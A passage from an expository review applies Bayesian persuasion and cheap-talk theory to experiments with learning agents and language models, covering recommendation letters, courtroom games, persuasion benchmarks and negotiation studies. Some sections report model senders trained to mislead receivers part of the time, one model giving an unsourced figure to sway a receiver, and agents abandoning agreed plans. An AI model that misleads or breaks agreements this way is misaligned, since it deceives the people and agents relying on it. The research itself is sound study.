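In Bayesian persuasion, the receiver knows what rule the sender follows in making claims, so it has less need to check each one. Commitment, as *Information Bargaining* defines it, requires the sender to choose the rule in advance, tell the receiver truthfully what it is, and then follow it. A school with a published grading policy does roughly this. Most experiments with artificial agents meet only some of these requirements.

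### The prosecutor's best rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the theory in 2011 with a courtroom example. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the prosecutor earns 1 for every conviction, deserved or not. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic test to order, and the judge sees the result.

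With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70 per cent of the time. With a perfect test, the judge convicts the guilty 30 per cent. The prosecutor can do better than either with a test that is wrong in a useful direction. Suppose it always reports "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also reports "guilty" for an innocent one with probability ε. After that report, Bayes' rule gives the judge's belief:

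probability of guilt = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7ε)

The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5, which requires ε ≤ 3/7. At ε = 3/7, the share of defendants convicted is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, knowing that half of those convictions are wrong.

No other rule gets more convictions. A Bayesian judge's belief in guilt, averaged over all possible results, must equal the initial 0.3. If the judge convicts a share q of defendants, and believes each time that guilt is at least 50 per cent likely, the average belief is at least 0.5q. Since that average is 0.3, q can't exceed 0.6.

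The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's reports. Verdicts are right 70 per cent of the time, the same as if the judge had ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone. At ε = 3/7 the judge is indifferent after a "guilty" report, and the theory assumes that an indifferent judge convicts. A careful prosecutor would choose a slightly lower rate.

Now suppose the prosecutor learns the truth privately and can tell the judge anything. Under the rule, the prosecutor reports "innocent" for four in seven innocent defendants and loses a conviction each time. A prosecutor who isn't bound by the rule would say "guilty" every time. The judge, expecting this, would still believe the probability of guilt is 0.3 and acquit. Changing what the messages mean wouldn't help, because if one message led to conviction more often than the rest, the prosecutor would always send it. In every cheap-talk equilibrium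 of this game, the judge acquits everyone.

A sender who can commit doesn't always withhold information. In the Crawford–Sobel game, such a sender would reveal the state exactly. The prosecutor prefers a test that only partly reveals guilt because the prosecutor cares only about the verdict, which must be either guilty or not guilty.

### Learning a rule worth following

*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) examines whether two learning programs can find such a rule. In the simplest game, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong and two thirds weak. A company's hiring department (HR) earns 1 for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one. The professor earns 1 for every hire. By the same reasoning as in the courtroom, the professor's best rule is to recommend every strong student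 and just under half of the weak ones. HR then hires almost two thirds of all students and gains almost nothing.

When HR is a program that learns from rewards, the professor's letter is part of its input. Whenever the professor changes how it writes letters, the same letter stands for a different mix of students, and what HR has learned about that letter goes out of date. In longer games, the messages also steer the receiver's actions, so they determine which situations it learns from. An agent that rewards others for cooperating has a simpler effect, because the rewards change only how the others update.

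To deal with this, Lin and colleagues gave the sender what they call the signalling gradient. It estimates how a small change in the sender's settings would change the sender's own payoff:

slope = average of W(ω, a) × [∇ log φ(m | ω) + ∇ log π(a | m)]

Here φ is the sender's rule for choosing a message m, π is the receiver's rule for choosing an action a, and W is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver takes that action in state ω. ∇ denotes the effect of a small change in the sender's parameters. The term with φ is the ordinary policy gradient, which REINFORCE also uses. The term with π measures how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's probability of taking that action. Calculating it requires access to the receiver's network, as does training a cooperative pair by passing the receiver's error back to the sender. But the signalling gradient weights the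 receiver's actions by the sender's payoff, so it can also train a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's.

Lin and colleagues argue that the ordinary gradient is biased because it leaves out the receiver's action. This seems wrong when the receiver's policy stays fixed during the calculation, because the ordinary gradient already averages over whatever the receiver does after each message. Adding a term for that action probably helps by making the estimate less noisy, since the sender can compute the receiver's reaction from the receiver's network instead of waiting to observe it.

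Neither term stops the professor from lying too much. Like the heat-pump adviser on a large commission, the professor gains by recommending more weak students as long as HR acts on the recommendations. Once ε, the share of weak students recommended, passes one half, HR does better by hiring nobody.

The remedy is an obedience constraint, a condition from the theory that makes each recommendation worth following. If the message names an action a, the receiver must not be able to gain by taking any other action a′ instead:

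Σ P(ω) φ(a | ω) [r(ω, a) − r(ω, a′)] ≥ 0

The sum runs over the states, P(ω) is the probability of each state, and r is the receiver's payoff. For a recommendation to hire, the condition becomes ⅓ − ⅔ε ≥ 0, or ε ≤ ½. Lin and colleagues subtract a penalty from the sender's objective whenever the sender breaks the condition, so the sender no longer gains by raising ε above ½.

They also loosened the condition so that messages don't have to name actions. For any two messages m and m′, a receiver that gets m must do at least as well by responding to m as by acting as though it had received m′. They made this change because a learning sender will sometimes recommend the wrong action, and a receiver that can only obey or ignore the sender soon learns to ignore it. With a larger set of messages, the sender can partly influence the receiver's choice.

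The table shows the outcome each training method reached in the letter game, over at least 15 runs. The payoffs are the theoretical values for those outcomes.

| Training of the sender | Outcome | Professor's payoff | HR's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either gradient, no constraint | nobody hired | 0 | 0 |
| Receiver's error flows back to the sender (a method called DIAL) | honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |
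| Either gradient, with constraint | nearly half of weak students recommended | almost 2/3 | just above 0 |

In this game, only the constraint affected the result, and the choice of gradient did not matter. The signalling gradient did matter in a harder game, played on small grids for 50 steps. The receiver was rewarded for reaching green apples but observed only its own position, while the sender observed everything and was rewarded when the receiver moved onto a red apple. The sender got less reward when the receiver could observe more.

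The sender's letters also became more honest when the researchers gave the penalty more weight or required the receiver to gain by some margin instead of merely not losing. When these settings were high enough, the sender hardly lied at all.

Lin and colleagues describe their method as doing without the commitment assumption. The professor never announces a rule, and HR has to learn from experience what the letters mean. But the professors trained only on their own reward ended up with no hires, so the penalty that the researchers added to the sender's objective took the place of a commitment. HR learned the average payoff from hiring after each kind of letter instead of applying Bayes' rule, which leads to the same decisions as long as the letters change slowly enough for HR to keep up.

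### Commitment written into a prompt

Several of the same researchers then adapted the letter game to ordinary language. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Llama-3.1-8B plays both the professor and HR. The professor reads a generated student file, with grades, projects and internships, and writes a letter. HR reads the letter and decides whether to hire the student.

Nobody trains the model's weights. A strategy here is a line in the prompt that sets the writing style, such as a positive tone, and the program searches for good lines:

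1. Each side starts with one style instruction.
2. The program plays every professor instruction against every HR instruction and records the average payoffs in a table.
3. A solver finds an equilibrium of that table, which may mix several instructions.
4. A language model proposes a new instruction for each side that should do well against the other side's mix.
5. The new instructions join the pool, and the search repeats until neither side finds anything new.

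Li and colleagues ran this on the letter game, the courtroom game and a game in which police tell drivers where they are patrolling. They report that the senders learned to tell the truth when it helped them and to mislead part of the time when it didn't, roughly as the theory predicts. After ten rounds of search, exploitability (how much the players could still gain by switching to their best replies) had fallen to about 0.1. That is close to equilibrium, though in the letter game the whole difference between honest letters and the professor's best rule is only a third of a point.

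This set-up nominally has all the parts of a commitment. The program fixes the professor's style in advance, puts the style and its probability into HR's prompt, and makes the professor write in that style. But the prompt describes the style in terms like "positive tone, 30 per cent of the time" and doesn't include how often a weak student gets a strong letter, which HR would need to apply Bayes' rule. HR is therefore asked to guess the student's quality "according to the Bayesian decision rule" with almost none of the information needed to do so.

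In Li and colleagues' tests, removing the stated commitment from the prompt hardly changed how often senders lied, but removing the obedience constraint, which they had again added as a penalty, changed it a great deal. They suggest that commitment emerges by itself when a sender has a reputation to protect. A simpler reading is that the penalty was already keeping the sender to its rule, as it did in 2023.

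They tested the receiver separately by fixing the sender's behaviour and checking whether the receiver found its best reply. It did in all three games. But the fixed senders revealed either everything or nothing, so the receiver didn't need any Bayesian arithmetic. A sender that lies three times in seven would have tested whether the receiver could do that arithmetic.

Li and colleagues also changed the courtroom example. They found investigations hard to model in text, so their prosecutor already has the evidence and chooses what to show, whereas the original prosecutor had to report whatever the investigation found. Because their prosecutor can leave facts out, the game is much closer to the situation in which the theory says persuasion fails.

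With the standard, safety-trained Llama model, the rate of honest reports about strong students and guilty defendants rose, fell and rose again during the search before settling at the optimum of 100 per cent. With a version of Llama 3 8B that had no safety training, the rate didn't swing in this way, but it didn't always reach 100 per cent, even where honesty was in the sender's own interest.

### Who gets to set the rule

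When Li and colleagues let the same professor and HR meet repeatedly and remember earlier meetings, the professor began honestly, learned that it did better by lying, and then lied less after HR retaliated. A receiver loses almost nothing by retaliating, because HR gains nothing from the letters under the rule that is best for the professor. HR can therefore refuse to read them until they improve.

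*Information Bargaining* argues that the sender in Bayesian persuasion has two advantages, knowing the state and making the first offer, which theorists have tended to treat as one. If the professor recommends a share x of weak students and HR follows the recommendations, the professor earns (1 + 2x)/3 and HR earns (1 − 2x)/3. The total is always 2/3, so the choice of x divides a fixed sum. The split is even when x = 0, which means the professor is completely honest. A receiver that could commit first would insist on this split.

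The experiment used language models as stand-ins for rational players, after testing them on the 62 of its 87 settings that have known answers. Outputs from the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated with those answers at 0.89 and 0.85. The researchers dropped the other three models, whose correlations were 0.49 (GPT-4.1-mini), 0.36 (DeepSeek-V3) and 0.28 (GPT-4o-mini).

The two models that passed then played repeated persuasion games, which have no agreed solution. The table gives o3's results in the plain mathematical version, averaged over 12 runs, next to those from an ordinary bargaining game with the same payoffs. The most a proposer could earn was 0.67.

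| Who makes the offers | Proposer's payoff, bargaining | Proposer's payoff, persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same player | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| The players take turns | 0.40 | 0.49 |

With a fixed proposer, the other side settled for almost nothing. Taking turns made the outcome fairer, as the bargaining view predicts, although the result of 0.49 was only about halfway between the maximum and an even split.

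Commitment was real in this experiment because the players agreed on a rule and the game carried it out, much like a contract. The receiver therefore had to judge an offer but never had to work out what a particular letter implied about a student, so the experiment reveals little about the use of Bayes' rule. A model selected because it reproduces textbook solutions, after a prompt telling it to be rational and self-interested, is a reasonable calculator for the theory. It is weaker evidence of how deployed models would bargain, particularly since three of the five models failed the check.

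### Persuasion without a rule

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) uses the theory to measure how persuasive models are. The study took 475 contested claims from collections of human debates. One model argued for each claim, and the receiver, Llama-3.1-8B, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after the exchange, which lasted either one round or three.

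| Sender | Average gain, one round | Average gain, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, for moving the receiver raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38, close to that of the untrained 8B model. The trained sender also did better with receivers it hadn't practised on. Against Mistral-7B, training with PPO raised the three-round gain from 1.34 to 1.67.

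The receiver mattered at least as much as the sender. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. Comparing persuasion scores across studies therefore requires knowing which model was the receiver.

The sender makes no commitment here. Its prompt mentions designing a signal, but it never announces a rule, and it argues for the claim whether or not the claim is true. Most of the claims have no settled truth. One claim is that governments make seat belts compulsory mainly to raise money from fines. When the receiver asked for evidence, DeepSeek-R1 replied that violations bring in billions, without giving a source, and the receiver moved towards the claim.

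The prompt describes the receiver as a Bayesian decision-maker and warns that the sender is trying to influence it, but adds that the sender "still uses the information objectively". That is an odd assurance, because the sender is an advocate. Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers judged the direction of the receiver's updates reasonable in 77 to 85 per cent of cases, depending on the round. This suggests that the replies look human, but it can't show that they follow Bayes' rule, because nobody knows what the correct belief would have been.

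The gains suggest that the receivers don't update as Bayesians. A Bayesian's belief shouldn't rise on average, however skilled the sender. In the courtroom example, the judge convicts 60 per cent of defendants instead of none, though the average belief in guilt stays at 0.3. This is possible only because verdicts are all or nothing. A seven-point rating follows belief much more closely, so an average rise of 1.27 points over hundreds of claims looks more like truth bias, or plain agreeableness, than Bayesian persuasion. The receiver's first ratings may instead have been systematically too low, but that would need to be shown.

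Cheng and You report larger gains when the receiver's initial confidence in the claim was medium to high, and they take this as support for the theory. The theory predicts the largest gains at medium confidence, but it does not predict large gains at high confidence. In the courtroom example, when the prior p is below 0.5, the prosecutor can convict a share 2p of defendants who would otherwise have gone free, so the gain grows until p reaches 0.5. Above that, the judge convicts anyway and the gain is zero.

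### Judges who do not follow Bayes' rule

The prosecutor's rule was fitted to a judge who applies Bayes' rule exactly. Psychologists and economists have long found that people don't, and Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, collect several formulas for how they go wrong. One describes a judge who moves only part of the way from the initial belief:

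belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × Bayesian belief

Another, due to Grether, works with odds, the chance of guilt divided by the chance of innocence:

odds after the report = (strength of the report)^β × (prior odds)^α

The strength of a report is how many times as often it comes up for guilty defendants as for innocent ones, which is 1/ε for the prosecutor's test. When α and β both equal 1, the judge follows Bayes' rule. A β below 1 means the judge underreacts to evidence, and a β above 1 means the judge overreacts. An α below 1 means the judge gives too little weight to how rare guilt was to begin with.

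These formulas strongly affect the outcome in the courtroom example. The table shows the results on the assumption that the prosecutor knows what kind of judge is sitting and chooses the highest false-accusation rate that still secures convictions.

| Judge | Highest usable ε | Defendants convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.43 | 60% | 70% |
| Moves four fifths of the way (χ = 0.2) | 0.35 | 55% | 75% |
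| Underreacts (β = 0.5) | 0.18 | 43% | 87% |
| Overreacts (β = 2) | 0.65 | 76% | 54% |

The judge who underreacts gets the best verdicts, because the prosecutor has to offer a more accurate test. The judge who overreacts does worse than one who acquits everybody. A prosecutor who wrongly assumed a Bayesian judge and used ε = 3/7 would get no convictions from either of the two cautious judges. Their belief after a "guilty" report would reach only 0.46 or 0.40, just short of the level needed to convict. The best rule for a Bayesian judge raises the judge's belief exactly to that level, so almost any underreaction prevents a conviction.

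Cheng and colleagues tested whether language models can play such judges. They split trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into pieces of evidence and presented them in three rounds. The prompt described one of the updating rules. The table shows how often each model convicted after the first round when the most incriminating evidence came first.

| Model | Bayes' rule | Pulled towards a fixed belief | Reluctant to change its mind | Overreacts |
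|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.0% | 26.1% | 77.2% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 37.3% | 52.8% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.5% | 6.8% | 21.8% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.9% | 47.0% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.5% | 97.5% | 90.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9% | 41.0% | 51.3% | 73.5% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that large models can follow the formulas and small ones can't, but size doesn't fully explain the results. The top three rows fit their conclusion well enough, since those models convicted less readily on the first batch of evidence, as a judge who clings to an initial belief normally should. But Llama-3.3-70B convicted more often when told to be reluctant, and GPT-OSS-120B barely reacted to any of the instructions. In the first column, models given the same evidence and the same instruction to use Bayes' rule convicted between 47 and 94 per cent of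 the time, so that instruction evidently doesn't make them judge alike.

The order of the evidence also mattered, though it makes no difference to a Bayesian who has seen all of it. Cheng and colleagues report that every model convicted more often when the strong evidence came first, even under the Bayesian instruction. (The rates after one round can't establish an order effect, because the two groups have seen different evidence by then.) They call this a bias towards first impressions, but they also describe convictions falling sharply when weak evidence followed strong, which sounds more like judges being swayed by the most recent evidence.

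Reinforcement learning brought small models closer to the formulas. Cheng and colleagues rewarded three of them for stating the belief given by the assigned formula, then tested them on parameter values they hadn't seen. The average error fell by about a quarter, to 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Mistral-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors of that size would still disrupt the prosecutor's plan. If a judge's belief were 0.17 below a Bayesian's, the prosecutor would need a report strong enough to raise a Bayesian's belief to 0.67, and could then convict at most 45 per cent of defendants.

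Finally, Cheng and colleagues trained senders against different kinds of judges. Senders trained against judges with a mixture of updating rules changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 per cent more than senders trained only against Bayesian judges, and the advantage held against GPT-5-mini, which was not used in training. In this game the court eventually hears all the evidence, so the sender controls only how and when to present it. In the paper's examples, the trained senders stress causal links, answer objections in advance and handle weak evidence more carefully. Most of this would have little effect on a judge who already knew how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

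## Coordination and negotiation between language models

In a negotiation both parties speak, both act, and each usually knows something the other doesn't. Their messages mix claims about private facts, such as what a pump is worth to the buyer, with statements of what the speaker plans to do. Many of these games also have several equilibria, and talking can help the parties settle on one.

### Which statements a negotiator can believe

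Suppose a heat pump is worth £10,000 to a buyer and costs an installer £4,000. Each separately enters a price of £6,000 or £8,000 into an online form. If the prices match, the sale goes ahead; otherwise, neither gains anything. At £6,000, the buyer gains £4,000 and the installer £2,000. At £8,000, the buyer gains £2,000 and the installer £4,000. Matching on either price is an equilibrium, but the buyer prefers £6,000 and the installer prefers £8,000. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes.

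In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) offer two tests of credibility. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true but not when it is false. An announced plan is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it.

| What the buyer says | Self-signalling? | Self-committing? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll enter 6." | Yes. A buyer about to enter 8 would want the installer to expect 8. | Yes. If the installer enters 6, the buyer should too. |
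| "Tuesday suits me better than Monday." (The installer is free on both days.) | Yes. A false answer gets the buyer the worse day. | Not a plan |
| "The pump is worth only 7 to me." | No. A buyer who values it at 10 also wants the lower price. | Not a plan |
| "Enter 6 and I'll recommend you to the neighbours." | No. The buyer gains if the installer believes it, true or not. | No. After the sale, recommending takes effort and earns the buyer nothing. |

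The installer can rely on the first two statements and should ignore the others. A statement can also pass one test and fail the other. In Farrell and Rabin's version of the Stag Hunt, a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner also hunts rabbits. This hunter wants the partner to believe "I'll hunt stag" even though it's false, so the message isn't self-signalling. It is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag does best by hunting stag too. The economist Robert Aumann argued that nobody should believe the message, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would help anyway.

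If only the buyer can speak, the buyer can settle the price by saying "I'll enter 6." But if both speak at once, the installer can say "I'll enter 8" just as credibly, so neither announcement settles it. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) showed that talk in such games can achieve only partial coordination if the players' interests conflict even slightly.

In the pump example, talk only partly solves the coordination problem. Without talk, in the equilibrium that treats the two parties alike, each enters its favoured price two thirds of the time, and the prices match in 44 per cent of cases. If both first announce a price at the same moment, follow the announcements when they match, and otherwise go back to guessing, then in equilibrium each announces its favoured price 80 per cent of the time. The announcements match in 32 per cent of cases, and guessing produces a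 match in 44 per cent of the rest, for a total of 62 per cent. Each party now expects to gain 1.87 instead of 1.33, which is still less than the 2 it would get by letting the other choose.

### Bargaining outcomes beside the equilibrium

Most negotiators also make binding offers, and delay costs them something. In the standard bargaining model, due to Ariel Rubinstein, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. Each round of delay multiplies a player's payoff by a discount factor δ, so a higher δ means more patience. In equilibrium they agree at once, and the first proposer's share is

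(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

where δ₁ belongs to the proposer and δ₂ to the other player. If both factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 53 per cent. If the other player's factor falls to 0.8, the proposer gets 71 per cent.

*GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024) used this game and two others to compare 13 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about 80,000 games. When the models had to split money, allowing free text alongside the offers raised efficiency (the share of the money left after delay) by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points. In a persuasion game, where the seller's goal was to sell the product whatever its quality, replacing a yes-or-no recommendation with free text reduced the share of good products that buyers bought by 9 to 19 points. Buyers also turned down fewer of the bad products.

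Shapira and colleagues suspect that free-form language adds noise when the parties have to establish a fact, but helps when they only have to agree. Farrell and Rabin's tests suggest a similar division. In a single round of the persuasion game, the seller has no self-signalling message, meaning one it would want believed only if it were true. In the splitting game, a proposal is useful even if nobody believes the reasons given for it.

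*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared bargaining more directly with an equilibrium. Nine models bargained over supply contracts in 9,840 negotiations. The seller could make each item for 30, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether demand would average 80 items or 40, and the two were equally likely. The buyer and seller took turns offering a quantity and a total payment, with a message attached, for up to ten rounds.

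A buyer's claim that its demand is low isn't self-signalling, because a buyer with high demand would also like better terms. Refusing an offer is more convincing, since a high-demand buyer loses more from delay. In equilibrium, when the seller makes the first offer, a high-demand buyer therefore accepts it, while a low-demand buyer refuses and the two settle in the second round. When the buyer makes the first offer, that offer reveals its demand and the seller accepts. Negotiations last 1.25 rounds on average.

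| | Share of possible gains | Rounds | Share left after delay | Loss-making contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 100% | 1.25 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 98.9% | 3.25 | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 96.4% | 2.93 | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.0% | 2.75 | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The models agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and usually found efficient contracts, but they took more than twice as long as the equilibrium. The loss from that delay depends on the discount factors in the prompt, which ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Since a round between language models takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat the loss of about a third as a stress test rather than an estimate of what a firm would lose. The models also agreed to some loss-making contracts, which is a clearer failure because both sides had instructions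 to reject them.

As theory predicts, patience had the largest effect on how the parties split the gains, explaining 90 per cent of the variation that the experiment's design could account for. But the split also varied by the model's developer in ways that the equilibrium can't explain. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. With GPT-5-mini, unverifiable messages helped the seller. Removing them and leaving only the offers raised the buyer's share from 41.9 to 51.3 per cent.

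The tone of an agent's prompt may also affect how it negotiates. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which entrants wrote the prompts for negotiating agents. Liang and Xu report that it included 182,812 negotiations. Agents whose prompts emphasised warmth were more successful, while those with dominant prompts gained more from the agreements they reached. Entrants chose their own prompts, so some of the link between tone and results may reflect skill at prompt-writing.

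### When partners think they have agreed

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) studies negotiation without binding offers, which would make clear what the parties had accepted. Two agents draw on a common pool of resources such as wood, stone and gold. Each has a budget and three private projects, such as one that turns three wood and two stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages before they submit their purchases independently. If their combined purchases exceed the pool's supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round. A game lasts four rounds.

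Yao and colleagues set the degree of conflict through the ratio of the best joint reward to the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. At a ratio of 1.0, both agents can carry out their best plans, while the competitive setting has a ratio of 0.5. They used three ratios and varied whether the agents kept the same partner and whether their projects changed between rounds, which made 12 conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in all six possible pairings. Each model could solve every scenario alone when it had all the information, so poor arithmetic can't explain much of what went wrong.

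The next table compares pairs that exchanged messages with pairs that had to choose without communicating. Joint efficiency is the pair's reward as a share of the best possible reward.

| | Joint efficiency | Rounds at the joint optimum | Rounds within supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (0.5), silent | 18.0% | 7.5% | 21.8% |
| Competitive (0.5), talking | 63.2% | 33.0% | 69.5% |
| Compatible (1.0), silent | 56.8% | 39.7% | 61.5% |
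| Compatible (1.0), talking | 87.2% | 70.2% | 91.2% |

These models used the channel, unlike the selfish reinforcement learners that ignored theirs. The silent baseline is easy to beat, though, because each agent knew nothing about its partner's projects. A fixed rule that neither agent takes more than half of any resource would have prevented every overdraw without any communication. Farrell and Rabin note that a rigid convention can do better than talk when interests conflict, but the experiment doesn't compare talk with such a convention.

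Even when the agents talked to each other, two thirds of competitive rounds missed the optimum. In 41.7 per cent of the overdrawn rounds, the agents had apparently agreed on a plan and then didn't follow it, according to a language model that Yao and colleagues used as a judge. The judge's labels matched human labels only moderately well, so the figure is rough.

These failures differ from most of the broken promises in the announcement games, where the agent often gained by breaking its promise. Suppose two agents have agreed on a division that uses up all the stone. If one then takes an extra unit, both lose their rewards. "I'll take six stone" therefore passes both credibility tests, and a listener would be right to believe it from a competent speaker.

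Two patterns recur in the transcripts. In one, the agent that proposed a division worked out a new one when buying, without referring to its proposal. In the other, the agent proposed a plan, its partner accepted, and the agent then switched to an allocation that appeared to give it a higher reward. Yao and colleagues think that in both cases the quantities agreed in conversation did not constrain the later decision. They acknowledge that they have not fully distinguished this from deliberate defection.

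Other failures reduced rewards less but lasted longer. Agents split a resource equally in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds were suboptimal. They often accepted a first proposal made before either knew what the other needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 44 per cent of the time and GPT-5 mini 21 per cent. Agents almost never took turns getting the larger reward, although this is an obvious way to share the gains when the best plan favours one side. They alternated throughout in only 2.2 per cent of the four-round games with fixed projects.

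Under competition, mixed pairs did better than copies of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8 per cent efficiency together, compared with 63.7 and 68.2 per cent respectively when each played itself. Yao and colleagues suggest that models do better together when their habits differ. Two copies may tend to make the same demand at the same moment.

The main fix they tested was to put both agents' projects in the prompt, in 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

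| Share of rounds, except efficiency | Projects private | Projects open |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrawn | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Joint efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| At the joint optimum | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Judge found that the agents misunderstood each other's position | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Judge found an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |

Openness nearly eliminated misunderstandings about what the partner needed, but barely reduced abandoned agreements. It also made agents more likely to repeat an allocation after a tolerable but suboptimal round, which they did 46.7 per cent of the time, up from 23.1 per cent. When Yao and colleagues also revealed each agent's reward function in a smaller variant of 12 games, 64.6 per cent of rounds reached the optimum.

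Clearing an agent's memory sometimes had an unintended benefit. When their goals were compatible, Qwen pairs repeated a poor allocation in 31 of 51 cases if both agents remembered earlier rounds, but in only 5 of 24 if one agent's memory had been cleared. Yao and colleagues also propose ways to hold agents to their commitments, but haven't tested any. A simple one is to copy the agreed quantities into the purchase prompt.

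### Why steadier play is not equilibrium play

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested whether messages make small models' choices more consistent from round to round. Pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B or Gemma 2 9B agents played four games for ten rounds each, with or without a one-sentence message before every choice. Agents changed their action between consecutive rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent of the time with them.

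*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory, found a similar effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, significant in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing. Both papers use the same four models, six framings, sampling temperature and number of Prisoner's Dilemma games per condition. The later paper doesn't cite the earlier one, so it is unclear whether they share game records. Either way, the later paper's Prisoner's Dilemma results aren't independent confirmation of the earlier ones, though its other three games are new.

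The two papers also measure stability differently. The earlier paper averages cooperation across all agents in each round and measures how far the averages stray from a smooth curve. The later one counts how often each agent changes its action. If half the agents cooperate only in odd rounds and the other half only in even rounds, average cooperation stays at 50 per cent. This pattern is perfectly stable by the first measure but as unstable as possible by the second.

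Much of the instability seems specific to two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen agents and 83.2 per cent of Granite agents changed their action after every round, even in Harmony, a game where one action is better whatever the partner does. Lorè and colleagues say the pattern would fit a tendency to avoid repeating the last output. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Messages increased switching in five of 96 comparisons, all with social or team framings.

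A message may change an agent's behavior even if the agent doesn't use its content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions with different text in place of the latest message. For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points compared with no message, and unrelated text beginning "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4. For Falcon, the unrelated text lowered switching slightly more than the real message did. These immediate effects are much smaller than the drop Qwen showed in full games, where messages also influence later decisions by changing the game's history.

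A pair of players can be steady without being in equilibrium. In Snowdrift, one of the four games, two players who both choose A get 3 each. If one switches to B, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1, and if both choose B they get nothing. In a single round, the pure-strategy equilibria are the two outcomes where the players choose differently, so a pair that always chose A would be steady but not at either of them. A pair that took turns choosing B would be at an equilibrium in every round but would still count as completely unstable.

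With messages, the share of Snowdrift rounds in which both agents chose A rose from 48 to 75 per cent, while the share at a one-round equilibrium fell from 27 to 18 per cent. The agents earned more. Both choosing A can be an equilibrium in a repeated game, but only if each agent would punish the other for switching to B, and a low switching rate can't show whether they would. The earlier paper argues that stability is valuable whatever equilibrium the agents reach, because a consistent system is easier to correct. That may be a good reason to want stability, but the agents may not have reached an equilibrium.

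### People talking to a model in a repeated dilemma

When a repeated game has several equilibria, talk can change which one the players expect. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested this with 234 people in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew that their partner was an AI. Each player got 30 if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. The game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round.

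If the partner will never cooperate again after a defection, defecting gains 7 immediately but loses 13 in each later round. With an average of four later rounds, the expected loss is 52, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. A promise to cooperate, backed by the threat of permanent defection, resembles "I'll hunt stag". It is self-committing, but a player who planned to defect would also want the partner to believe it.

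| Partner and chat | Person cooperated | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% |
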